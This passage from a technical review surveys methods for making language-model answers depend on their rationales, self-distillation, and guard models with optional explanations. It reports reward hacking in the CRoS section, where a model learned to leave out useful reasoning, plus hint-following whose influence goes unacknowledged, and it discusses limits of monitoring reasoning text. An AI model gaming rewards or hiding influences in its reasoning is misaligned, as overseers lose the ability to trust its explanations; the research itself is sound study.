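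Papers usually multiply the score by 100. On this scale, human explanations scored 14.7 on the three-option version of CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. A T5 system that wrote a separate explanation for every option, then judged each option with its explanation, scored 10.3 and 6.7. A model that learned to answer and explain as two separate tasks, and generated explanations without its answer as input, scored −7.1 and −15.8. None of the four explaining systems differed significantly in accuracy from a model that only answered. The largest drop was 2.1 points on CoS-E, but with about 1,000 test questions, a real loss of that size can't be distinguished from chance.

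LAS cannot show that the answer came from the explanation. One of the four systems wrote its explanation after choosing its label, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice, yet the system's LAS score still matched the human score on e-SNLI. A high score means that an explanation fits the answer and helps an observer predict it. To test whether the answer depends on the explanation, one still has to change the explanation.

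### PINTO and SCOTT

Two methods from 2022 and 2023 tried to train this dependence directly. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, had GPT-NeoX write one rationale for each answer option. A small T5 model then scored each option given the question and that option's rationale. In training, it also saw corrupted rationales R′, and the loss had a term for each case:

loss = −log p(y | x, R) − Σ_a q(a) log p(a | x, R′)

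The target q in the second term is a softened version of the correct answer, with 1 − ε of the probability on the correct option and the remaining ε spread evenly over all options. With five options and ε = 0.5 (an invented value), the correct option gets 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.1. A model that is 99% sure of its answer without a usable rationale therefore incurs a penalty until its confidence falls to about 60%.

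To corrupt a rationale, the training program either blocked the model's attention to it or replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, with the method chosen at random. Blocking attention turns the example into a rationale-free one with a softened label. PINTO therefore mixes both modes but deliberately trains the model to make uncertain predictions in direct mode, which is a drawback for a developer who also wants to use that mode.

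The table compares PINTO with label-only training and with training on the same rationales without the penalty. The scores are averages over four runs.

| Dataset | Label-only: accuracy | No penalty: accuracy | No penalty: LAS | PINTO: accuracy | PINTO: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68 | 59.48 | 18.75 | 61.67 | 24.22 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 58.12 | 57.11 | 1.50 | 60.87 | 3.35 |
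| OpenBookQA (science) | 55.85 | 56.65 | 17.03 | 58.85 | 18.02 |
| QASC (science) | 35.58 | 37.50 | 37.91 | 37.82 | 38.98 |

The penalty raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.8 points. The lead over label-only training is partly due to the knowledge in GPT-NeoX, but that knowledge doesn't account for the gain from the penalty, because the model without the penalty had the same rationales.

PINTO's answers still depended only weakly on its rationales. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA when it was given rationales written for a different question with the same options. Without the penalty, accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.4 points, so the penalty made the drop about three to four times as large. But PINTO still answered about 59% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly with rationales for the wrong question, so it probably made most of its decisions directly from the question.

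Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, went further and trained a model to give wrong answers when the rationale called for them. GPT-NeoX acted as teacher and wrote a rationale r for the correct answer y to each question, and another, r′, for a wrong answer y′. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The correct answer is no, but the student, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, also had to answer yes after a rationale that argued for yes. Its loss was:

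loss = −log p(r, y | x) − log p(y′ | x, r′)

The second term covers only the answer, so the student learns to follow the misleading rationale but not to write it. The same question now has two possible answers, so the question alone no longer determines which to give.

A keyword at the start of each example told the student whether it was factual or counterfactual, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers as facts. The student could therefore have learned to follow rationales only when it saw the counterfactual keyword. But its rationales also became more faithful with the factual keyword, so the training carried over at least partly.

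Wang, Wang and colleagues also changed how the teacher wrote rationales, because they found that 37 of 100 sampled GPT-3 rationales did not justify the answer. They made the teacher favour words that became more probable when it saw the correct answer instead of a wrong one. On StrategyQA, annotators judged that 63% of the resulting rationales supported the answer, up from 48%.

On CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, QASC and the fact-checking dataset CREAK, the method raised LAS and kept accuracy comparable to other students'. A student trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate, but its answers depended little on the rationales it wrote. When the researchers replaced half the tokens in those rationales, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points. Larger students were more accurate and less faithful, as one would expect if a stronger direct path makes the rationale less necessary.

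### Rewarding reasoning that the answer needs

Newer methods work on reasoning that the model writes itself. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) is similar to PINTO. It swaps an operator in the reasoning, such as a plus for a minus, and penalises the model if it still gives its original answer.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replaced one reasoning step at a time with an irrelevant fact from the same domain and had the model continue. They measured how much the original answer's log-probability fell, then fine-tuned the model on the coherent continuations where the fall was large. For Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, fine-tuning raised the average fall from 0.07 to 0.72. Replacing a step made the original answer about 7% less likely before fine-tuning and about half as likely afterward.

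Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy for any of their three models. However, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and the reported error ranges do not overlap. In the other eight comparisons, accuracy changed by between −3 and +7 points. The method may also work against its aim, because in the highest-scoring examples the correct answer follows reasoning that has gone off course, which could teach the model to disregard the reasoning.

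Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried two remedies for decorative reasoning. For eight tasks where it was worst, they fine-tuned the model on a few worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning, excluding the final answer from the fine-tuning loss. Using 64 solutions raised causal importance after reinforcement learning from about 0.05 to 0.4, and accuracy tended to rise with the number of solutions. The original model may have been unable to reason usefully about these tasks. The second remedy, which needs no worked solutions, adds the causal importance score to the reward for a correct answer. This made the answers depend more on the reasoning and left accuracy about the same.

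Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found that models can exploit this reward. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. With the causal importance reward, it wrote 316 tokens per answer, compared with 1,890 when only correct answers earned a reward. The share of informative steps fell from 52% to 31%, and accuracy on the new puzzles fell from 41.8% to 34.2%. Yu, Chen and colleagues think the model learned to leave out useful information, which made its answer closer to a guess and more likely to change when they cut the text. Accuracy fell by only two points on the kinds of puzzle used in training, which may be why the earlier study found no drop in accuracy.

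Rewarding a model for changing its answer after an inserted mistake had a different side effect. The share of texts in which the model corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. This is predictable, because a model that catches mistakes gets less reward.

CRoS avoids both problems by keeping every step and changing only their order:

score = log p(answer | steps in order) − average log p(answer | shuffled steps)

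Among the correct responses to a question, those with higher scores receive more reward. Accuracy on the new puzzles was 46.8%, five points higher than when training rewarded only correct answers. When Yu, Chen and colleagues averaged over many responses to each problem, the lead was only 1.6 points, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The score comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it measures whether the order of the steps affects that copy, which is only indirect evidence about the model in training.

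The clearest gain was in how often the reasoning acknowledged outside influence. Yu, Chen and colleagues added hints to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases after CRoS, compared with 20.2% before training and 18.8% after training for correct answers alone.

The model also followed hints more often, with a sycophancy score of 0.218, compared with 0.139 after training for correct answers alone. If this score is the share of answers that a hint changed, hidden influence became slightly more common, at 14% of answers (0.218 × 0.66) compared with 11% (0.139 × 0.81), even though a smaller fraction of the influence was hidden.

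### Checking explanations against edited prompts

A model can also become more faithful if its explanations change to fit its decisions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, developed this approach, which continues the earlier work on LAS. One round of their training has five steps:

1. Add a cue to a two-option question, such as a professor's opinion on the answer.
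2. Run the model with and without the cue.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the prompt with the cue, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more probable and the misleading reasoning less probable.

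The model may go on trusting professors. The training only teaches it to admit this when it is true, and not to claim it otherwise. The main measure therefore combines the share of influenced answers that a reader of the reasoning detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly clears:

G-mean = √(share detected × share cleared)

If a reader detects 25% of the influenced answers and clears 81% of the others, G-mean is 0.45. Always reporting influence would not help, because the reader would clear none of the uninfluenced answers and G-mean would be zero.

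With the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b, G-mean rose by about 35 points on cue-based tests. Hase and Potts also tried more general edits, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, but the simulator's accuracy on these rose by only about two points. The training also didn't carry over to cues against an option instead of for it. The model seems to have learned mostly how to report one kind of influence, and less about how to explain its decisions in general.

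Planted cues are a narrow test because the developer already knows the cause. In 2026, researchers also built training data from surprising behaviour in real conversations. An AI agent edited the prompt and reran the model until it isolated a cause. In one case, a model kept misreading the range of a simple function, and the error nearly disappeared when the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

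From these records, models learned either to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour or to explain the behaviour in their own words. Training on predictions helped both models tested, Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, even on planted hints absent from the training data. After training on explanations, only the larger model improved notably on hints. Prediction alone has limited use, because a developer can run the edited prompt and see what happens.

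The records also allowed a test of whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on records of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did after the same training. The models had probably learned general patterns in the behaviour that any capable model could pick up, rather than a way to inspect their own processing.

### Do rationales reduce reliance on misleading cues?

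Training data contain accidental cues to the correct label. In SNLI, for example, the words "nobody" and "sleeping" often occur in contradictions, so a model can guess the label from them without comparing the two sentences. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether training a model to write explanations, using human-written examples, makes it rely less on such shortcuts. They used six models with 140 to 774 million parameters.

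Every training question appeared twice, once with only its label and once with the label followed by a rationale. The models were then tested on questions where the cues point to the wrong answer, and on separate sets designed to expose shortcuts.

When BART-large was trained on 1,000 SNLI examples, rationales raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the ordinary test and 2.0 points on the questions with misleading cues. Shuffling the rationales between examples lowered these scores by 0.6 and 2.5 points, so their content mattered. But with more training data, rationales often made models rely more on the misleading cues. Within a model family, rationales generally helped larger models more or hurt them less. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed, and small gains on the hard questions were often within the error range.

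The kind of rationale also mattered. BART-large gained 2.2 points with 1,000 ECQA rationales that explain why the right option is right. It lost 4.1 points with rationales that explain why the other options are wrong, and 2.3 points with both kinds combined. Shortening the harmful rationales did not help, so their length was not the cause.

These models wrote the label before the reasons, so the reasons could not correct a label chosen from a cue. Ross and colleagues did not test models that wrote the reasons first. Their results do show that a model can learn to write reasons like those people give and still use a shortcut to choose the label.

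### When the rationale is wrong

A strict link between rationale and answer makes explained mode more informative, but it also carries every mistake in the rationale into the answer. The earlier formula for accuracy with self-written rationales shows the trade-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of a model's rationales point to the right answer. A loosely dependent model answers correctly after 95% of those rationales and 45% of the others, for an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 85%. A strictly dependent model always follows its rationale, so its explanations account for every answer, but its accuracy is only 80%.

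PINTO and SCOTT avoided a clear loss of this kind, but PINTO, at least, had made its model only slightly dependent on the explanation. The loss should grow as the answer depends more on the explanation.

Dependence also lets anyone who can edit the rationale influence the answer. If a person corrects all the rationales in the example, the strict model reaches 100% and the loose one 95%. Consistent with this, PINTO gained more than its competitors from human-written rationales, and SCOTT's students improved more when they received better ones. False text gains the same influence, and Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly read reasoning they did not write, such as retrieved documents, tool output and other models' notes.

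Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks the text has little influence on the answer, and on hard tasks the model follows errors before a monitor can intervene. The second point seems too pessimistic. If the model follows its errors, a reader who finds a wrong step has good reason to distrust the answer, which is what monitoring is for. Monitoring is harder when the answer does not depend on the text, because the reader then learns little about the answer by checking whether the reasoning is sound.

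Ideally, a model would follow sound steps and reject unsound ones. Most of the tests and penalties above cannot detect this, because a model that corrects a swapped operator and reaches the right answer scores the same as one that ignored the line. Yu, Chen and colleagues also found that CRoS made their model less willing to decline unanswerable questions. They suspect that the model produces an answer while reasoning and then sticks to it, and that this may be an unavoidable result of rewarding dependence on the explanation.

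None of these methods makes direct mode easier to understand, because a direct answer has no rationale to change. A developer can run the same input again in explained mode, but the rationale it produces comes from a different run. Even if the two answers agree, the model may have relied on a cue for one and an argument for the other. To check this, the simulator test could be adapted so that a simulator reads the rationale from explained mode and predicts the model's direct answers to edited versions of the input. If the predictions were no better than those made without the rationale, the rationale would not apply to direct mode.

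## Teaching direct mode from a copy that sees the rationale

When a developer mixes formats in one dataset, nothing in the loss makes direct mode agree with explained mode. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) trains for that agreement by running the same model in two roles. The teacher gets the question and its gold solution, while the student gets only the question. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the solution affects the weights although the student never reads it or has to write it. The method is called on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities, and "on-policy" means that the comparison uses text the student wrote.

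### One training step

One question in the paper asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. A training step on it works like this:

1. The student gets the question and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher gets the question, the reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14) and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. The training program places the student's answer after this prompt instead.
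3. At each position in the answer, both copies give a probability to every possible next token.
4. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over all positions.
5. The program changes the student's weights to reduce the loss. The teacher keeps the weights that the model had before training.

If x is the question, r the solution and s the student's answer of T tokens, the loss is:

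loss = (1/T) Σ_t KL(p_teacher(· | x, r, s_<t) ‖ p_student(· | x, s_<t))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up a term for every possible next token v:

KL = Σ_v p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student has written "The derivative starts with" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Term in the divergence |
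|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 × log(0.90/0.50) = 0.529 |
| 3x | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 × log(0.05/0.40) = −0.104 |
| 5x | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) = −0.035 |

The divergence at this position is 0.39. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, shows that each token's raw score changes in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Here that difference is 0.40 for "6x", -0.35 for "3x" and -0.05 for "5x", so the score of "6x" rises and the other two fall. The student gets such a correction at every position, even if its final answer is wrong.

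Zhao and colleagues cap each term in the loss because the two copies' predictions differed more on stylistic words than on mathematics, and those words dominated the loss. Without the cap, accuracy fell during training. However, the cap can also block useful corrections. Two later studies set it at 0.05, and a term above the cap no longer changes the weights, so the student in this example would not be trained towards "6x".

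The solution is privileged information, which is available during training but not when the model is used. Robert and Qader trace the idea to a theory that Vapnik and Vashist published in 2009. In that theory, the extra information helps the learner identify difficult examples but is not used to make the final decision. Lopez-Paz and colleagues later showed that distillation fits the same framework.

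### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on three sets of 30 contest problems. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same problem.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
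| GRPO, best scores | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best scores | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

The best scores use the point in training with the highest test result on each contest, which inflates the scores of both methods. After 100 steps, self-distillation had gained 5.4 points for the smallest model, 0.2 for the middle one and 1.6 for the largest. Only the first gain is clearly larger than noise, since one problem is worth over three points on a single contest. Fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered accuracy at every size. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the solutions are concise and taught the models to reason less.

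All these scores come from tests in explained mode, where the model reasons before answering. During training, the student wrote its answers in direct mode and the teacher scored them in explained mode. The original results therefore don't show whether direct mode improved.

### Changing what the teacher sees

If the gains come from the solution, they should shrink when the teacher gets less of it. Several groups tested this later in 2026. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained five models with both copies in the same mode, and three Qwen3 models with the original combination of a direct student and an explained-mode teacher. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) ran both copies of Qwen3-4B in direct mode. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues,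 2026) kept the original combination, and the table shows its results for Qwen3-8B. For each thing the teacher saw besides the question, the table gives the change in average accuracy from the untrained model, in points.

| Setting | Its solution | Its answer only | Another problem's solution | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mode, five models, answers up to 256 tokens | +0.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 | – |
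| Same mode, five models, answers up to 1,024 tokens | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | – |
| Both in direct mode, Qwen3-4B | +4.4 | −3.4 | +7.4 | −17.8 |
| Explained-mode teacher, three Qwen3 models | +2.7 | – | – | +1.9 |
| Explained-mode teacher, Qwen3-8B | +4.5 | +4.6 | – | – |

When both copies used the same mode, a teacher given only the correct answer lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 5.0 points. Li and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the training with wrong integers in place of the correct answers. Accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 41% or 42% with wrong ones. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, it fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to between 57% and 59% with wrong ones.

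In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, showing the teacher the solution to a different problem worked at least as well as showing it the solution to the student's problem. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose from 20.4% to 41.4% with the different problem's solution and to 31.1% with the correct problem's solution. With Qwen3-4B, a single algebra example, repeated throughout training, raised accuracy from 18.7% to 28.5%, and the same example with an error added raised it to 29.6%. But physics examples lowered accuracy to 15.9%, and a worked solution of 1 + 1 lowered it to 4.3%.

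So the teacher needed some substantial mathematics in its prompt, but it did not have to be the mathematics of the problem being solved. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the example changes how the teacher works, and that the student learns to work the same way. They trained each version only once, so the ranking of the successful versions is uncertain, but the failures are too large to be due to chance.

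Their 17.8-point drop with no extra information is odd, because if both copies have the same weights, mode and prompt, the divergence is zero and training changes nothing, as Qiu and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. The two prompts presumably differed in wording or layout, in which case even a difference that adds no information can do that much damage.

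In the last row of the table, unlike the others, a bare answer worked as well as the full solution. Tian and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-4B, but with Qwen3-1.7B the bare answer was 1.8 points worse. The bare answer probably worked this well because their teacher also worked in explained mode, which gave it a second advantage over the student.

### An advantage that comes from the mode

Qiu and Agarwal separated the two advantages. They trained three Qwen3 models three times each and tested them on five contests. With an explained-mode teacher and a direct-mode student, showing the teacher the solution eventually made the student less accurate. After 100 steps, students whose teacher had seen only the question were more accurate in direct mode by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, though the difference at 1.7B could be chance. The solution did help early on, with a lead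 of one or two points after 20 steps.

This has been called reasoning arbitrage because direct mode gains from the same model's explained mode, and the gold solution adds little. The three-model comparison by Li and colleagues is consistent with this, with gains of 2.7 points with the solution and 1.9 without it.

Part of this gain may be mode leakage. Li and colleagues found that direct-mode accuracy rose from 15.8% to 19.6% while the mean length of direct answers grew from 5,510 to 14,093 tokens. The share of Qwen3-4B's direct answers containing "wait" rose from 32% to 47%. But with a direct-mode teacher, answers grew almost as long and accuracy did not improve, so length alone does not explain the gain.

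Much of the model's ability in explained mode also failed to carry over to direct mode. Qiu and Agarwal repeatedly trained the model on problems it had failed in all 16 direct attempts. Afterwards it solved them in 3% to 7% of direct attempts, compared with 62% to 78% in explained mode. The test was small, with 11 to 60 problems and at most about 30 weight updates.

When both copies work in explained mode, the teacher's only advantage is that it sees the solution. In that setting, the standard method lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points from where they started, while a variant called Purified OPSD raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points from the same baseline. Purified OPSD gives less weight to tokens that the solution alone would predict and keeps the target close to what the untrained model predicts from the question. A gold solution can therefore help, but the gain is small and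 depends on filtering the teacher's signal.

### Why a teacher with the answer can teach badly

The teacher does use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal had it write its own answers to problems that the model had failed 12 times. The teacher solved 0% to 3% of them from the question alone and 41% to 64% with the solution. When it continued a student's answer from just after a mistake, it recovered in 49% to 66% of attempts without the solution and 75% to 89% with it.

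Yet when asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, the teacher with the solution flagged only 13% to 26% of those that contained an error. In most settings, it also diverged from the student no more on wrong answers than on right ones. A teacher can recover from a wrong step by returning to the solution it was given, without having assigned that step a lower probability. The student then gets no signal that the step was wrong.

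A bare answer creates a different problem because the teacher can work backward from it. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by putting a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt and letting the teacher write a full solution. For example, when the right option was C and the prompt gave A, the teacher argued that A was correct and the other options were wrong. The teacher's solution ended at the planted answer in 26 of 44 science questions and 25 of 40 biology questions.

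They compared the teacher that had an answer in its prompt with a prompt-tuned teacher, which is the same model with a few hundred trainable vectors in front of its input. Training adjusts these vectors on questions and correct outputs while the model's weights stay fixed. The prompt-tuned teacher reached the same wrong answers on 7 science and 5 biology questions, so the teacher with an answer in its prompt reached them about four to five times as often.

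That ratio overstates what the experiment shows about prompt tuning. The prompt-tuned teacher never saw the planted answer, so it could match that answer only by chance, about 14% to 16% of the time. The more useful result is the other teacher's, which followed a wrong answer in about 60% of cases, compared with the 13% or 14% expected by chance. Even this is indirect evidence about training, because there the teacher scores the student's text and writes none of its own.

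### What a student can absorb

The student has to give one set of probabilities for a question, whichever solution the teacher received. If r can vary for the same question, the average divergence without the cap is lowest when:

p_student(v | x, s_<t) = Σ_r p(r | x) p_teacher(v | x, r, s_<t)

This has the same form as the equation that connects direct mode with explained mode, which here becomes the training target.

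Learning the teacher's average prediction can give the student the right probability for an answer but make the text before it overconfident. Suppose that half of the inputs that look alike to the student have the answer yes and half have the answer no, and that the teacher always gives the right one a probability of 95%. The student learns to give each answer a probability of 50%, which is correct. But a teacher that has the answer is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe", so the student learns to avoid these words too, even though it lacks the teacher's information.

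Robert and Qader consider this the main harm specific to self-distillation. Such words often mark where a model tries another approach, and the model needs them when it has no solution to rely on. Robert and Qader cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which privileged information lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% (relative) but helped models trained only to follow instructions.

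One criterion from robotics is that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. In one project, a driving model that saw the exact position of every object taught a model that had only a camera. This worked because the camera image also shows where things are. If the teacher acts on something the camera cannot show, the student can learn only an average of the teacher's actions, which may be wrong in every case. Weihs and colleagues named this the imitation gap.

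By this criterion, mathematics is a favourable case because the solution follows from the question. But a model may need many written steps to find the solution, so what it can learn depends on its ability and on how much it is allowed to write. The dementia records are a harder case because they do not determine who will fall ill. The student could not work out from a record, however long it reasoned, which side a teacher that knew the outcome would take.

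The criterion also suggests giving the teacher less information. Tian and colleagues replaced each solution, which averaged 657 tokens, with a hint of 18 to 39 tokens. A hint named a strategy, described the problem without committing to a method, or gave only the problem's category. With the best kind of hint, the 4B model scored 1.4 points higher than with the full solution, and the 8B model scored 1.6 points higher. The 1.7B model scored 0.3 points higher with the full solution. This fits the criterion, since a student can often work out a problem's category by itself. But a category gives the teacher so little information that the gain may again come mostly from explained mode, and they did not test a teacher with no hint.

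Another option is to give the teacher information that matches the student's own mistakes. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher saw a copy of the student's answer with only the wrong steps rewritten. The students were 5.3 points more accurate than students whose teacher saw reference solutions, which had changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including those that were already right.

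### Rationales for recognising emotions

Most of this research uses worked mathematics problems. *OmniOPSD* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to judgements about emotion, sentiment and intent in video, speech and text. A larger model first used each training recording and its correct label to write a rationale that described facial expressions, tone of voice and wording. Only the teacher saw the rationale and the label. The student explained its interpretation of the recording and then gave a label, and it also received a small reward for correct labels.

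The rationale influenced the teacher's preference for individual words. In one case where the student's label was wrong, it led the teacher to favour "subdued" over "light" and "playful" in the student's explanation. On three tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.6 to 1.4 F1 points higher when its teacher saw the rationale than when its teacher saw only the label. These rationales come from known labels, which caused problems in the dementia study, but here they mostly describe things the student can also see and hear.

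On those three tasks together, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.9 points at 3B and 0.2 at 7B. On four unfamiliar tasks, it did worse than the untrained model, with the average falling from 25.3 to 24.7 at 3B and from 27.5 to 23.9 at 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO lost even more at 3B.

The benefit was also largely confined to explained mode. On the three training tasks, the 3B model scored 40.2 when it explained first and 37.7 when it answered directly, while a model trained with GRPO scored 37.4 and 37.5 in the same two modes. This is not surprising, because the student had practised only with explanations, but it means that conditioning the teacher on a rationale does not by itself improve direct mode.

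### Self-distillation or a mixture of formats

No study here compares self-distillation with training on a mixture of formats using the same data. The closest is the original comparison between self-distillation and fine-tuning on the solutions. Training the model to produce the solutions lowered its accuracy, while showing them to the teacher as context raised it. But the fine-tuning data included no direct examples.

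Training on a mixture requires text in both formats, and the model learns to write in the style of that text. Self-distillation needs only questions and some extra material to show the teacher, and in the original combination of modes the questions alone may be enough. But the model must already be good at using the material it is shown. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on written reasoning, self-distillation cut its accuracy from 34.7% to 2.0%, and only 3% of its outputs still gave the answer in the required format.

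Self-distillation also takes more computation per example than training on a mixture, which needs only one pass over stored text to make predictions and one to correct the weights. Self-distillation has to generate an answer first, then run both copies over it and compare about 150,000 probabilities at each position. It does take less computation than reinforcement learning. For 50 steps on mathematics, Li and colleagues used 0.7 to 2.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 114 to 280 hours for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The difference comes from generating less text. At an equal budget, self-distillation was slower, taking 20.6 seconds per step compared with 11.2 for GRPO, according to a measurement cited by Robert and Qader.

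A mixture protects explained mode by continuing to train it. With self-distillation, the effect on explained mode depends on which modes the student and teacher copies use. Li and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, whose average accuracy in explained mode was 53.5% before training. It rose to 56.2% when a direct-mode student learned from an explained-mode teacher, but fell to 50.7% when both used explained mode and to 36.6% when an explained-mode student learned from a direct-mode teacher. A developer who wants to keep both modes should therefore train the student in direct mode with a teacher in explained mode.

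For short decisions, self-distillation may add little to label-only training. If the student's whole answer is one word, the teacher and student can be compared at only one position. A teacher that has seen the correct label y gives it a probability close to 1, so the divergence is close to −log p_student(y | x), the loss used in label-only training. The result differs only if the teacher gets a rationale that leaves some doubt. If the rationale makes "yes" 80% probable, the student's target is 80% instead of 100%, which might improve its calibration, though none of these studies tested that.

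## Safety decisions with optional explanations

Many chatbots run alongside a guard, a second model that checks messages against a set of rules. The guard has to be fast because it processes every message, but a person reviewing a blocked message will want to know which rule it broke. Most messages therefore need only a verdict, and a few also need a reason.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trains guard models with up to 8 billion parameters to enforce whatever rules a chatbot's operator writes. Most guard models detect fixed kinds of harm, such as violence or hate speech, so they would miss a chatbot promising a refund against company policy. Air Canada was held legally responsible for refunds after its chatbot made this mistake.

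DynaGuard first trains on 80,000 examples, half from the researchers' own collection of rules and conversations and half from existing safety datasets. A random third of the examples include a rationale before the verdict, and the rest have only the verdict. When there is a rationale, the loss covers both the rationale and the verdict. The model then goes through a round of reinforcement learning, where it always reasons before giving a verdict.

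The software starts the guard's output with one of two markers, which determines whether a reviewer gets only the verdict or also the reasoning that led to it. In direct (verdict-only) mode, a further marker after the verdict makes the guard add an explanation. Requesting explanations only for blocked messages this way takes little compute, but the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict because the verdict comes first.

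Guards usually get an F1 score instead of an accuracy, because most messages are harmless and a guard that never objected would have high accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really break a rule, recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the guard flags, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 messages break a rule, and the guard flags 25 messages, 18 of them correctly. Precision is 72%, recall is 90% and F1 is 80%.

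On 543 test conversations with rules absent from training, the largest DynaGuard model scored 72.5 in direct mode and 73.1 with reasoning. That difference reflects only a few conversations and could be chance. On six existing safety tests, the model averaged 79.6 in direct mode and 81.1 with reasoning. Reasoning scored higher on five of the six, so it probably has a small real advantage there.

Testing whether the rationales improved direct mode requires a comparison with a label-only model, because a small gap between the modes does not show that they did. Hoover and colleagues trained a label-only model with 4 billion parameters, using only their own data. It scored 75.9 on their test, compared with 75.4 for the full recipe. On WildGuard, a safety test unlike its training data, it scored 53.2, compared with 68.0. The full recipe also included reinforcement learning, so the rationales may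 not account for all of that 15-point difference.

### A controlled mixture

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, made the cleaner comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one safety dataset with labels only, with a rationale in every example, and with a rationale in a random half of the examples. DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct labels and wrote the rationales, and the researchers removed or regenerated any that mentioned the label. The table gives F1 scores. The custom policies are rules given to the guard only at inference time.

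| Training | Mode in use | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Direct | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Rationale in every example | Explained | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Rationale in half | Direct | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Rationale in half | Explained | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the standard tests, training on the mixture scored 1.5 points higher in direct mode than label-only training, despite using half as many direct examples. None of the mixtures on CommonsenseQA and QuaRTz did this. One difference is that the loss here includes the rationale, which is also how reasoning dropout differed from scaffolding in the robot experiments. The gain is small, and the reported variation is across repeated outputs from one model, not repeated training runs.

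Explained mode helped mainly when the rules changed. Most of its lead on custom policies comes from CoSA, a test whose rules can permit content that ordinary safety rules forbid, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal case. On CoSA, a model trained only on labels scored 81.8, and one trained with a rationale in every example scored 88.2. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest using direct mode while the rules stay the same and switching to reasoning when the rules are new.

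However, reasoning does not always help with new rules. GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model trained to reason about fixed kinds of harm, scored 51.1 on DynaGuard's test in direct mode and 22.0 with reasoning. Its reasoning may have kept returning to the harms covered in its training.

The switch saves time. A direct verdict took 0.019 seconds on average, and full reasoning took 2.7 times as long. Guards trained on one-sentence rationales took only 35% longer than direct ones. They matched full reasoning on the standard tests but lost most of its advantage on custom policies.

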